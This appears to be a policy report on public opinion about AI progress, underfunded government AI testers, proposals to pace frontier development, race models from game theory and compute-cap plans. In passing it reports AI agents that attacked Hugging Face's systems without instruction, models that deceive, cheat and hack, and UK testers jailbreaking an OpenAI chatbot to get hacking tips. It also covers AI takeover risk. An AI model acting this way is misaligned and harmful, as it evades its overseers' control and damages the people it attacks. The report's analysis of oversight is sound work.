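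- Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that six in ten registered voters thought the use of AI, as opposed to its development, was moving too quickly.

Pew's 63% in February and AP-NORC's 64% in September aren't comparable, so they don't show that opinion held steady. Pew had an extra option for people who were unsure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three speeds. Excluding Pew's unsure respondents, 75% said "too quickly". Public concern could have fallen since February, or some people who chose Pew's unsure option might otherwise have said "about right". The Republican figures are also hard to compare. YouGov found 66% of Republicans saying "too quickly" around the start of June, 12 points more than AP-NORC did in September. President Trump has spoken against slowing AI down, which may have changed some Republicans'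 minds, but the two pollsters also used different questions and samples.

None of these questions tests what people know. Someone who thinks AI improves a little each year and someone who knows that METR's time horizon doubles every few months can both answer "too fast". Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) comes closer by asking people how much they feel they know about AI. In March 2026, 45% said a great deal or a good amount, compared with 47% in April 2025. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that chatbot use had risen substantially since the summer of 2024, and that about one in four adults now use chatbots every day. Using public models more has evidently not made people feel better informed. But self-ratings can fall when people learn how much they didn't know, so they measure knowledge less well than a quiz would.

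A useful quiz would include questions with known answers, such as whether AI companies use models that they haven't released, whether an AI agent has broken into another company's computers without anyone telling it to, and whether US federal law requires a government test before a company releases a new model. Asking the public, AI researchers and members of Congress the same questions would show what each group doesn't know. Repeating the quiz every six months would show whether public understanding is falling further behind.

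### Misjudging the pace, or lacking a way to act

The public may underestimate how fast AI is improving, but it has noticed the improvement. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. Most of the public also thinks AI is moving too fast, as do some of the people building it. Mills quotes Anthropic's alignment lead, who wrote in September that development "is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

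The two groups may have different things in mind. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry was self-driving trucks. Slower training runs might not help the driver much if companies kept deploying existing models.

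People have little confidence that anyone will act on these concerns. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21% trusted the Republicans more, a difference well within the margin of error. The largest group, 39%, said neither party could do a good job. The Fox News poll found that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, a share that has barely changed since 2023. These results are more consistent with a public that sees a problem but lacks a way to act on it than with one that hasn't noticed. The polls didn't measure how much people would give up for slower progress, or whether AI would change anyone's vote.

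Specific knowledge still matters. A voter who believes that labs don't use their unreleased models has no reason to ask for rules on internal use, however worried they are about AI in general. Concern is already widespread, so more publicity about the dangers would probably add little to it. Facts about what happens inside labs would be more useful, along with an official body that people trust to check them.

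### How ready governments are on paper

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), assesses how well 24 countries have prepared for frontier AI risks. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, published it in November. The assessment divides six dimensions into 22 indicators, and those into 130 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. Researchers looked for public evidence of each fact, mostly in laws and on official websites, with a cutoff of August 31, 2026. They then placed each country in one of five tiers on each indicator. The top two tiers, S and A, count as "relatively stable arrangements".

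Each percentage below is the share of a dimension's country ratings that fell in the top two tiers. For example, verification and compliance has three indicators and so 72 ratings, of which 26 (36%) were in the top two tiers.

| Dimension | Ratings in the top two tiers | Weakest indicator | Countries in the top two tiers on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Governance structure, resources and ability to implement | 7 of 24 |
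| Risk monitoring, early warning and response | 44% | Registering AI systems, auditing them and detecting anomalies | 6 of 24 |
| Coordinated governance and capacity building | 41% | Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders | 7 of 24 |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 of 24 |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Mitigating risks and controlling deployment | 5 of 24 |
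| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Governing data, supply chains and open-source models | 5 of 24 |

Countries have done best at work done through documents and meetings. Sixteen have stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, and 14 participate steadily in international bodies. They do worse at the practical work that an event like the Hugging Face attack would require. Only about 40% have stable arrangements for responding to incidents and learning from them.

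The assessment is limited as a measure of whether oversight keeps up. It is the first in a planned annual series, so it cannot yet show a trend. A "no" means only that the researchers found no public evidence, which counts against countries that keep their safety work secret. France, Germany and Italy each get credit for the same EU regulations. Most importantly, each country counts equally, although very few host a frontier lab. Ethiopia's deployment rules have little effect on what OpenAI does in California, and the assessment deliberately gives no overall score for the US or any other country. The writing group works mainly at Chinese institutions, and the contributors include companies that such rules would cover, among them Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, so readers have reason to check the detailed published criteria before relying on the totals.

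### The government bodies that test models

For the labs covered here, the capacity of a few official testers matters more than an average over 24 countries. The best known are CAISI in the US and the UK's AI Security Institute.

CAISI is very small. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. Transformer counts about $15 million this year by including half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. The UK institute has almost six times that amount and more than three times the staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that CAISI gets about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The two ratios differ mainly because the second leaves out the loan. Both imply a British budget of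 around $80 million to $90 million a year.

The UK's AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, while CAISI probably has around 30 people. The British testers also seem to find more vulnerabilities. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the testers got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for several major 2026 models list vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found.

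Neither body can compel a lab to cooperate. The EU has more legal power because its AI Act has placed obligations on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

Several proposals would give CAISI more money:

| Proposal | Annual budget |
|---|---|
| Bill that the House science committee approved in June | $20 million |
| IFP's estimate for a limited version of CAISI | $26 million |
| Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
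| IFP's estimate for doing everything the government has asked of it | $84 million |
| Estimate by Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor | close to $100 million |

OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost about 500 times CAISI's budget that year. If OpenAI's compute spending grew threefold a year from 2024 to 2026, it rose ninefold while CAISI's regular funding stayed flat. Going from $15 million to $84 million would be a 5.6-fold increase, equal to about 19 months of growth at OpenAI's rate. Testing doesn't have to grow as fast as spending, because one good test can be used on many models. But IFP's estimate assumes that tests can be used for many years before they need major updates, and recent experience with cybersecurity and AI research benchmarks suggests they need updating much sooner.

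Even in the $84 million plan, most of the money would go to staff. IFP sets compute at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or a little under $6 million a year. By comparison, OpenAI's executives said the Navier–Stokes proof alone cost millions.

Hiring may be harder than finding the money. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, federal pay tops out at around $250,000, far below what AI companies offer. The administration's 2027 request would fund 34 new posts for AI work at CAISI's parent agency. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the government should recruit experts for temporary "tours of duty".

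CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April the administration removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His replacement resigned within months, and the head of the parent agency now runs CAISI as well. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear that politics could shape or suppress the center's findings, while others hope that closeness to the president will bring it influence and money.

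CAISI has lacked influence more than anything else. Earlier in 2026 the administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI appears to have tested the model at issue days before it went offline, and its head reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer found that these tests had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers and several business leaders. A larger budget would have paid for more tests, but no law required those advisers or business leaders to read the results.

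## Deciding whether to slow down

If testers, security teams and governments can't grow fast enough to keep up, a lab can close the gap by improving its models more slowly. In the summer of 2026, many people inside the frontier labs began to argue for this.

### The case for slowing

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic. By August the letter had more than 1,300 signatories, according to *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, an analysis by Fist and Khan from the think tank IFP. The signatories want the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they don't specify a speed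 limit, danger threshold or date.

The signatories also differ in how much slowing they have in mind. Mowshowitz collects some of their views in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. One signatory, Dean Ball, expects a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Another, Drake Thomas of Anthropic, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%, but calls the number very approximate.

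In September, Dario Amodei went further than the letter. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that labs must slow down now, though progress "will still seem fast". It proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside each lab, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday.

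Taken together, the letter and the essay make roughly this argument:

1. AI is already speeding up AI research, and labs may be close to automating it.
2. If capabilities advance much faster, labs may no longer understand or control what they build.
3. Labs and governments could use extra time to reduce that danger.
4. Competition keeps each company and each country from slowing down enough alone.
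5. So they need a way to slow down together. (Amodei adds that they need to start using it.)

METR's study inside Anthropic supports the first premise, although its plausible range for the speed-up is 1.3-fold to threefold. Before that study, Fist and Khan noted that Epoch AI's public index showed no recent acceleration.

Amodei supports the second premise mainly with the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, more capable but no better behaved, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The attack is strong evidence that a lab can lose track of its agents, but much weaker evidence for that timetable. The essay offers no calculation for the timetable, and the agents were far less inclined to attack under OpenAI's ordinary settings.

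Fist and Khan consider the risks plausible but hard to evaluate. They recommend preparing now to slow down, but doing so only if the danger materialises. The letter's request is therefore easier to justify than Amodei's, because someone who doubts that the danger is close can still want the means to slow down.

### What labs would do with the time

Calls to slow down date back to at least March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. It asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They warned that labs had an incentive to skimp on safety to release products sooner.

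Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say how to use it. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. Studying them to learn how to control later systems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and Amodei calls them an "almost endless gold mine". He thinks an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk.

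This answer is good for research on models' behaviour, but weaker for everything else that takes time. Hiring government testers, passing laws and building secure data centres don't require a model worth studying, and a country that had started on them in 2023 would be better prepared now. Amodei's own essay lists time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing.

The argument can also work against slowing. If stronger models teach researchers more, there will always be a reason to build the next one before slowing down. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), by two philosophers who oppose a race, lists this among the better arguments for racing. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent people at every kind of mental work.) The paper adds that capable models can do safety research themselves, so slowing AI might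 slow safety research too. Amodei's argument requires current models to be strong enough to learn from but weak enough to study without disaster. They do seem strong enough to learn from. Whether they can be studied without disaster depends on how well labs contain them, and the labs' record from the summer of 2026 is poor.

### Objections about the cost

The strength of the objection that rivals would pull ahead depends partly on the size of the lead. A country that slows alone can gain at most about as much time as its lead, unless it is willing to fall behind. Suppose American labs lead Chinese labs by six months (an invented figure) and drop to half speed while the Chinese labs continue as before. The Chinese labs draw level after 12 months, by which time the American labs have made six months' worth of progress, so they have gained six months. At a quarter of full speed, the Chinese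 labs draw level after eight months, and the gain is still six months. The gain would be larger if the rivals depended on copying the leading country's models, because they would slow down too.

Amodei proposes lengthening the American lead. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he also asked Washington in his essay not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling and remote access to data centres. China's commerce ministry saw the essay as more evidence that the US wants "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology policy observer, complained that Amodei accepts that Chinese cooperation will eventually be needed while openly trying to widen the American lead. The chip controls may well allow more time for the second step of the plan, but they make the third step harder.

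Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply to the objection more directly. They argue that racing is clearly right only if the rival is certain to race, and that one country's choice affects the other's. They also doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest, which would make coming second less frightening than advocates of racing suppose.

A great deal of money also depends on speed. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares at valuations in the trillions, and investors will expect steadily better models. This pressure is a reason to doubt that labs will slow down, but it has little bearing on whether they should. Slowing research would not waste all of the investment. Fist and Khan propose moving staff and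 compute from the riskiest research to spreading existing AI through the economy, which brings in revenue. However, a company valued on the models it might build in 2030 could lose much of its value.

The cost to people who are waiting for AI's benefits is harder to dismiss. Amodei expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and writes of losing a father to a disease that became curable a few years later. An illustration shows how much the answer depends on whose benefits count. Assume that AI brings equal benefits every year for 50 years, that a catastrophe would forfeit all of them, and that slowing down costs one year's worth. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the slowdown pays for itself by cutting the chance to about 8%. Someone who can benefit only in the next five years would lose a fifth of the total, and even removing the risk completely would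 not make up for it. (This leaves out the harm a catastrophe does to people who are alive already, which would favour slowing.)

Some of the delay may be avoidable. Hospitals and laboratories do not yet make full use of existing models, and a pause in frontier research would not have to stop work on specialised tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Neither side has shown how many cures depend on the next general model and how many depend on better use of existing ones.

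### Objections to the people asking

David Sacks chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers and was the White House's AI "czar" until March 2026. He has no objection to labs slowing down if they pay for it themselves. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his advice to them that labs can avoid building superintelligence, or AI that greatly exceeds human ability, simply by agreeing not to. He opposes suspending competition law "so you can form a cartel" and replacing product liability with government approval. He told CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that "this is becoming a panic". The labs kept asking for rules anyway, and *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same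 day.

People who don't share Sacks's politics can also be wary of such requests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently ahead. Limiting the pace of development while one company leads could help it keep that lead.

*Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026) is a reply by one of the letter's signatories, who knows some of the others and believes they are sincere. They may be, but sincere people can propose rules that happen to protect their employers, so a rule's design is better evidence than the motives behind it. Useful questions are whether the rule binds only the few largest developers, whether smaller companies may catch up while the leaders wait, and whether the leaders have any say in enforcing it.

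Sacks's alternatives also have weaknesses. A lab that slows down without an agreement can lose customers to one that doesn't. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it pays out only after the harm, and a company can't pay more than it owns. Liability therefore works better for a faulty product than for an attack that does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The technology writer Ed Zitron doubts the warnings. *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands* (Zitron, 2026) responds to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September and warned that labs were racing to build systems they could not control. Zitron complains that Coxon offered few specifics and made "poorly-programmed cloud software" sound like an unstoppable force for which nobody is responsible. He argues that such talk also draws attention away from harms that have already happened, such as pollution from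 the gas turbines that power a data centre and a suicide that led to a lawsuit against OpenAI.

Anthropic's productivity figures deserve some suspicion as marketing, because the company published them while preparing to sell shares. Marketing is a less likely explanation for the reports of the attack on Hugging Face, because the victim disclosed it first, outside investigators studied it, and few companies would choose that kind of publicity. Zitron is right that slower training would do nothing about polluting turbines. But if careless engineering caused the attack, as Zitron's description suggests, that is also a reason to take more time.

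Finally, labs might waste the extra time. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation, whom Mowshowitz quotes, believed in August that only about 20 of OpenAI's more than 1,000 researchers worked on keeping self-improving AI aligned and under control. At that staffing level, an extra year adds 20 person-years of work. Moving 100 researchers from capability research would add 100 person-years in that year and would also slow capabilities. Shavit lists projects that ordinary machine learning researchers could start at once. One is to remove every known way of cheating from an old set of training tasks, train a model on what remains, and see whether it still learns to cheat. A lab that asks for more time without reassigning any researchers has not made a convincing case that it is short of time.

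### The opposite criticism

Some critics think the plans on offer are much too weak. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, wants a halt to AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an intense effort to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would have American labs resume as slowly as they could without losing.

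Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are large. The underlying disagreement is about how long it takes to make advanced AI safe. The American lead and tighter chip controls might provide enough time if the work takes a year or two, but if it takes ten years, the lead is too short for any purely domestic plan. Both numbers are judgements, since neither Amodei nor Lifland has a method for measuring how long the work would take.

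Pausing first is risky because the outcome depends on how China responds. American labs would have to give something up, so a pause would be a more credible signal than an essay that also asks for export controls. But it would also use up their lead while diplomats talked. President Trump shows little interest in trying. Mills quotes a post that reads "Whoever wins AI, WINS!"

Senator Bernie Sanders has demanded a pause on different grounds, citing the labs' own promises. In a letter that Mowshowitz reprints, Sanders reminds OpenAI that it said in 2025 it would "halt further development" of models at its "critical" threshold until it had strong safeguards. OpenAI had just treated its Astra model as critical, but it tightened security and interrupted training only briefly.

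The scope of a pause can matter more than its length. The AI Futures Project estimates that delaying one large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland suspects this estimate is slightly too low. The group favours limits on research compute and a required delay before a new model is used to help build the next one.

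### Why no lab slows down alone

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, makes the fourth premise precise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the following numbers to illustrate the pro-racing view, which they reject. The first number in each cell is lab A's payoff and the second is lab B's. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
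|---|---|---|
| Lab A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B paces (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, though each would get 3 if both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, also quoted by Mowshowitz, says that the labs closest to automating research feel locked into one.

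The table leaves out any danger that racing creates for everybody. Suppose each lab that races adds an expected loss of x to both labs, through the chance of a shared disaster. With x = 1.5, the payoffs become:

| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A paces | 3, 3 | −1.5, 2.5 |
| Lab A races | 2.5, −1.5 | −1, −1 |

Now A's best choice depends on what B does. If B paces, A prefers to pace (3 rather than 2.5), and if B races, A prefers to race (−1 rather than −1.5). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. Pacing together and racing together are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each lab expects the other to do.

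With these payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if x is below 1 and a stag hunt if x is between 1 and 2. If x is above 2, each lab should pace regardless of what the other does. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks the labs have reached this third case. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, he argues that the danger already makes frontier capability research irrational, and that a lab that stops makes it easier for others to stop. Mowshowitz was not ready to agree in August but had become less sure.

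The two games require different kinds of agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, each lab wants to cheat even when it fully trusts the other, so promises alone achieve nothing and an agreement needs penalties. With the numbers above, a penalty of more than 1 removes the gain from cheating on a lab that paces, and a penalty of more than 2 makes pacing the better choice whatever the other lab does.

In the stag hunt, a lab that trusts the other to pace has no reason to cheat, so each lab needs assurance that the other will pace. Lab A should pace if it thinks the probability that B will pace is at least 2 − x, which is 50% when x is 1.5 and 80% when x is 1.2. Public commitments, inspectors and a common starting date can all raise a lab's confidence. Better evidence of danger can also help, by lowering the confidence each lab needs, but both labs have to believe it. If B thinks x is only 0.5,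 B will race, and A's best response is to race as well, even if A thinks x is 1.5.

The September endorsements are consistent with both a stag hunt, in which each lab would slow down if it expected the others to, and a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by continuing whatever the others do. They could help labs coordinate in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma they require no sacrifice and don't change what labs do. If a lab gave up something valuable before its rivals did, that would be better evidence of which situation it thinks it is in.

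A lab that slows down may not make the world any safer if its rival carries on to the same disaster, a complication at the centre of the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Suppose the loss x is the same whether one lab races or two. Against a rival who races, A then gets 2 − x by racing and −x by pacing. Racing is better by 2 however large x is, which makes it hard for one lab to end a race. The paper concludes that fear of coming second will dominate. In this small example, though, pacing together is also stable once x is above 1, so two labs that trust each other have no reason to start racing.

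### What the formal models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known model of speed and safety. Each team has a fixed level of ability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. More safety makes a team slower, so the team with the highest score for ability minus safety wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

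Take two teams that know each other's ability, with the leader ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. That is worth doing when s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), the value of letting the leader win. Rearranging gives the highest safety the leader can afford:

s = Δ / e (or 1, if that is smaller)

With a gap of 0.3 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6 and cuts that chance to 40%. Close races between bitter rivals are the most dangerous in the model, and, surprisingly, teams can become more reckless when they know more about each other's progress.

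Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a different conclusion about information. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction g of the maximum development speed. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. The two economists summarise the danger of racing as a single "effective hazard", a rate of disaster per unit of time, and find two cutoffs:

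- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't keep pacing together in the kind of equilibrium the paper mainly studies, where each firm responds only to the current state of the race. This cutoff equals the profit growth that both firms give up by pacing.
- Above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer stable in the same sense, and pacing is.

Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both stable, as in the stag hunt. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A constant hazard of 0.5 means a 39% chance of disaster in the time it takes two racing firms to multiply their profits by about 2.7. Firms in this example tolerate a lot of danger because they can lose only their own future profit. If they also counted harm to everyone else, they would pace at lower levels of risk, which is a good argument for having governments set the pace.

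Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model. If a firm's rival sees new capabilities only after a delay, the firm can build a larger lead before the rival responds. At moderate levels of danger, firms keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams choose once, so they use information about a rival mainly to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to detect a breach and respond. Real labs are closer to the second case, because they choose repeatedly and often use models for months before releasing them. This supports disclosing how capable a lab's internal models are, but not the methods that would help a rival catch up.

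Being behind seems particularly dangerous. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a repeated game in which unsafe development earns more points in every round but adds to a player's risk of losing everything. Two players who always choose safety can expect 59 points each. Two who never do can expect 68 each if they avoid losing everything, so they do worse on average once that risk exceeds about 13%. Players took the unsafe option when they fell behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader waits and lets the follower catch up. A plan to slow down while preserving a large American lead would instead require the follower to accept the position in which the temptation to cut corners is strongest.

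*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem between states. Each of two states either pauses or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. One of four situations arises, depending on the size of the lead, the winner's advantage and the harm from losing control: both race, both pause, both would pause if they trusted each other, or the leader pauses while the state that is behind races. Pausing is stable under a wider range of conditions when winning brings less of an advantage, or when neither state is sure it could win. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

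All these models simplify in ways that matter. Most have two players who agree about the payoffs. Roussel and colleagues treat a pause as removing the risk completely. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, so waiting always helps. That assumption excludes the objection that safety research needs stronger AI models. The models show how a given level of danger changes the players' choices, but estimating that level requires evidence about real systems.

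### What should change a decision-maker's mind

Someone deciding whether to support a slowdown can look for the following:

- Repeat measurements of the pace. An estimate near threefold, covering open-ended research as well as well-specified tasks, would strengthen the case for slowing. One near 1.3 would weaken it.
- Another coordinated attack by agents, this time with ordinary safeguards on. It would show that the repairs were not enough. A year without one is reassuring only if outsiders could have seen it happen.
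- The results of pauses that labs have already taken. If OpenAI or Anthropic can point to dangerous behaviour that the extra weeks removed, and an outside evaluator agrees, longer pauses look worthwhile.
- Where new safety findings come from. If researchers are still learning a lot from year-old models, they could use more time. If nearly every advance depends on the newest model, a long pause would achieve less.
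- Reassigned staff. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, quoted by Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. A lab that agrees can move its researchers accordingly.
- China's response. A Chinese lab that delays a model after an American one does so would be strong evidence for a stag hunt. If Chinese labs speed up instead, a domestic slowdown can gain roughly the length of the American lead, and whoever proposes one should say what they would finish in that time.

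## Slowing by moving compute or by waiting

A lab can slow down while keeping its chips running, either by moving them from capability research to customers and safety work or by keeping its newest model out of capability research for a set time. The lab keeps earning money in both cases, so a company can accept either more easily than a shutdown. Both depend on outsiders knowing how the chips are used.

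### Publishing how a lab uses its compute

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a detailed plan for moving compute, which the AI Futures Project published in November. It starts with a compute allocation disclosure, an audited statement of how a lab divides its compute among uses, and then limits one of those uses:

1. The lab logs every workload in a database, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip, the time and who ran it. Entries for research jobs also record the code and data, any agents the job started, and the agent that started the job, if one did.
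2. It converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100.
3. It classifies each workload as capability research or something else, using both AI and human reviewers, and estimates how much compute sat idle.
4. It publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, conversion ratios, unresolved discrepancies and estimated error rate.
5. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.
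6. The lab caps the share of compute that goes to capability research, either voluntarily or because a regulator requires it.

The conversion in step 2 can change the result a lot. In an invented example, a lab uses 1,000 chip-hours on old chips to serve customers and 1,000 on new chips for research, and each new chip does the work of 2.5 old ones. Research takes 50% of the raw chip-hours but 71% of the weighted total (2,500 out of 3,500). A lab close to its cap would prefer a ratio that understates the performance of its research chips, which is a good reason to publish the ratios.

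Step 3 is the hardest. Dean and Larsen count work as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Building a tool that helps agents find bugs would therefore count against the cap. This rule closes an obvious loophole, but it discourages safety research that happens to make models more useful. They admit that they can't define capability research precisely and that there are many edge cases.

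To help readers judge the lab's classification, each disclosure would describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the lab did not count as capability research, with larger projects more likely to appear. If 10% of the compute in that category really went to capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30). If the figure were 2%, the chance would be 45%, rising to 97% over six disclosures. Sampling works only if readers can recognise a capability project from the lab's description.

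In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* had suggested a way to avoid most of this sorting. A lab would have to spend at least 70% of its compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research whose code and results it publishes, with limited exceptions. A lab that used the published share for capability research would pay for all of it and give its competitors the benefits. But labs would keep their best methods out of any experiment they had to publish, which could make the safety work less relevant to their real models. The group therefore suggested starting with a safety minimum of about 5%.

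Dean and Larsen give an example of a hypothetical lab's disclosure before and after the lab moves its compute.

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer use that the lab trains on | 66% | 20% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Programs that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

According to Anthropic documents cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, safety work took about 6% of research compute in one week of 2026, and paying customers accounted for at most 27 to 38% of compute spending. One week is a short sample, and a lab that can choose which week to publish could pick a favorable one. Disclosures every two weeks would prevent this.

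### How much a cap slows research

A cap on the share of compute is not a cap on the amount. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 60% of it for capability research. Over the next six months its total doubles while it cuts the capability share to 15%. Capability research then gets 15% of 200 units, or 30, which is half of what it had. If the total keeps doubling every six months, as Anthropic's compute spending did between mid-2025 and mid-2026, the amounts develop like this:

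| Month | Total compute | Capability share | Capability compute | Capability compute without the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| 6 | 200 | 15% | 30 | 120 |
| 12 | 400 | 15% | 60 | 240 |
| 18 | 800 | 15% | 120 | 480 |

By month 12, six months after the share reaches 15%, growth has offset the cut and capability research has as much compute as it started with. At threefold growth a year, OpenAI's rate, this second doubling would take 7.6 months instead of six. The cap still leaves the lab with only a quarter of the capability compute it would otherwise have had. But holding capability compute at 30 units requires halving the share every six months, to 7.5% at month 12 and 3.75% at month 18.

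Selling more service to customers could also pay for more chips, 15% of which would go to capability research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company puts into research and development. Growth can't cancel such a cap, but a fast-growing lab would give up more each year under it, so the lab would have a stronger reason to oppose it or cheat.

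Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would add about a year before an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration in which AI improves AI. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. The AI Futures Project makes estimates like this with a simulation called the AI Futures Model. In August it ran the model with 5% of compute left for capability research, using the median assumptions of two of its forecasters.

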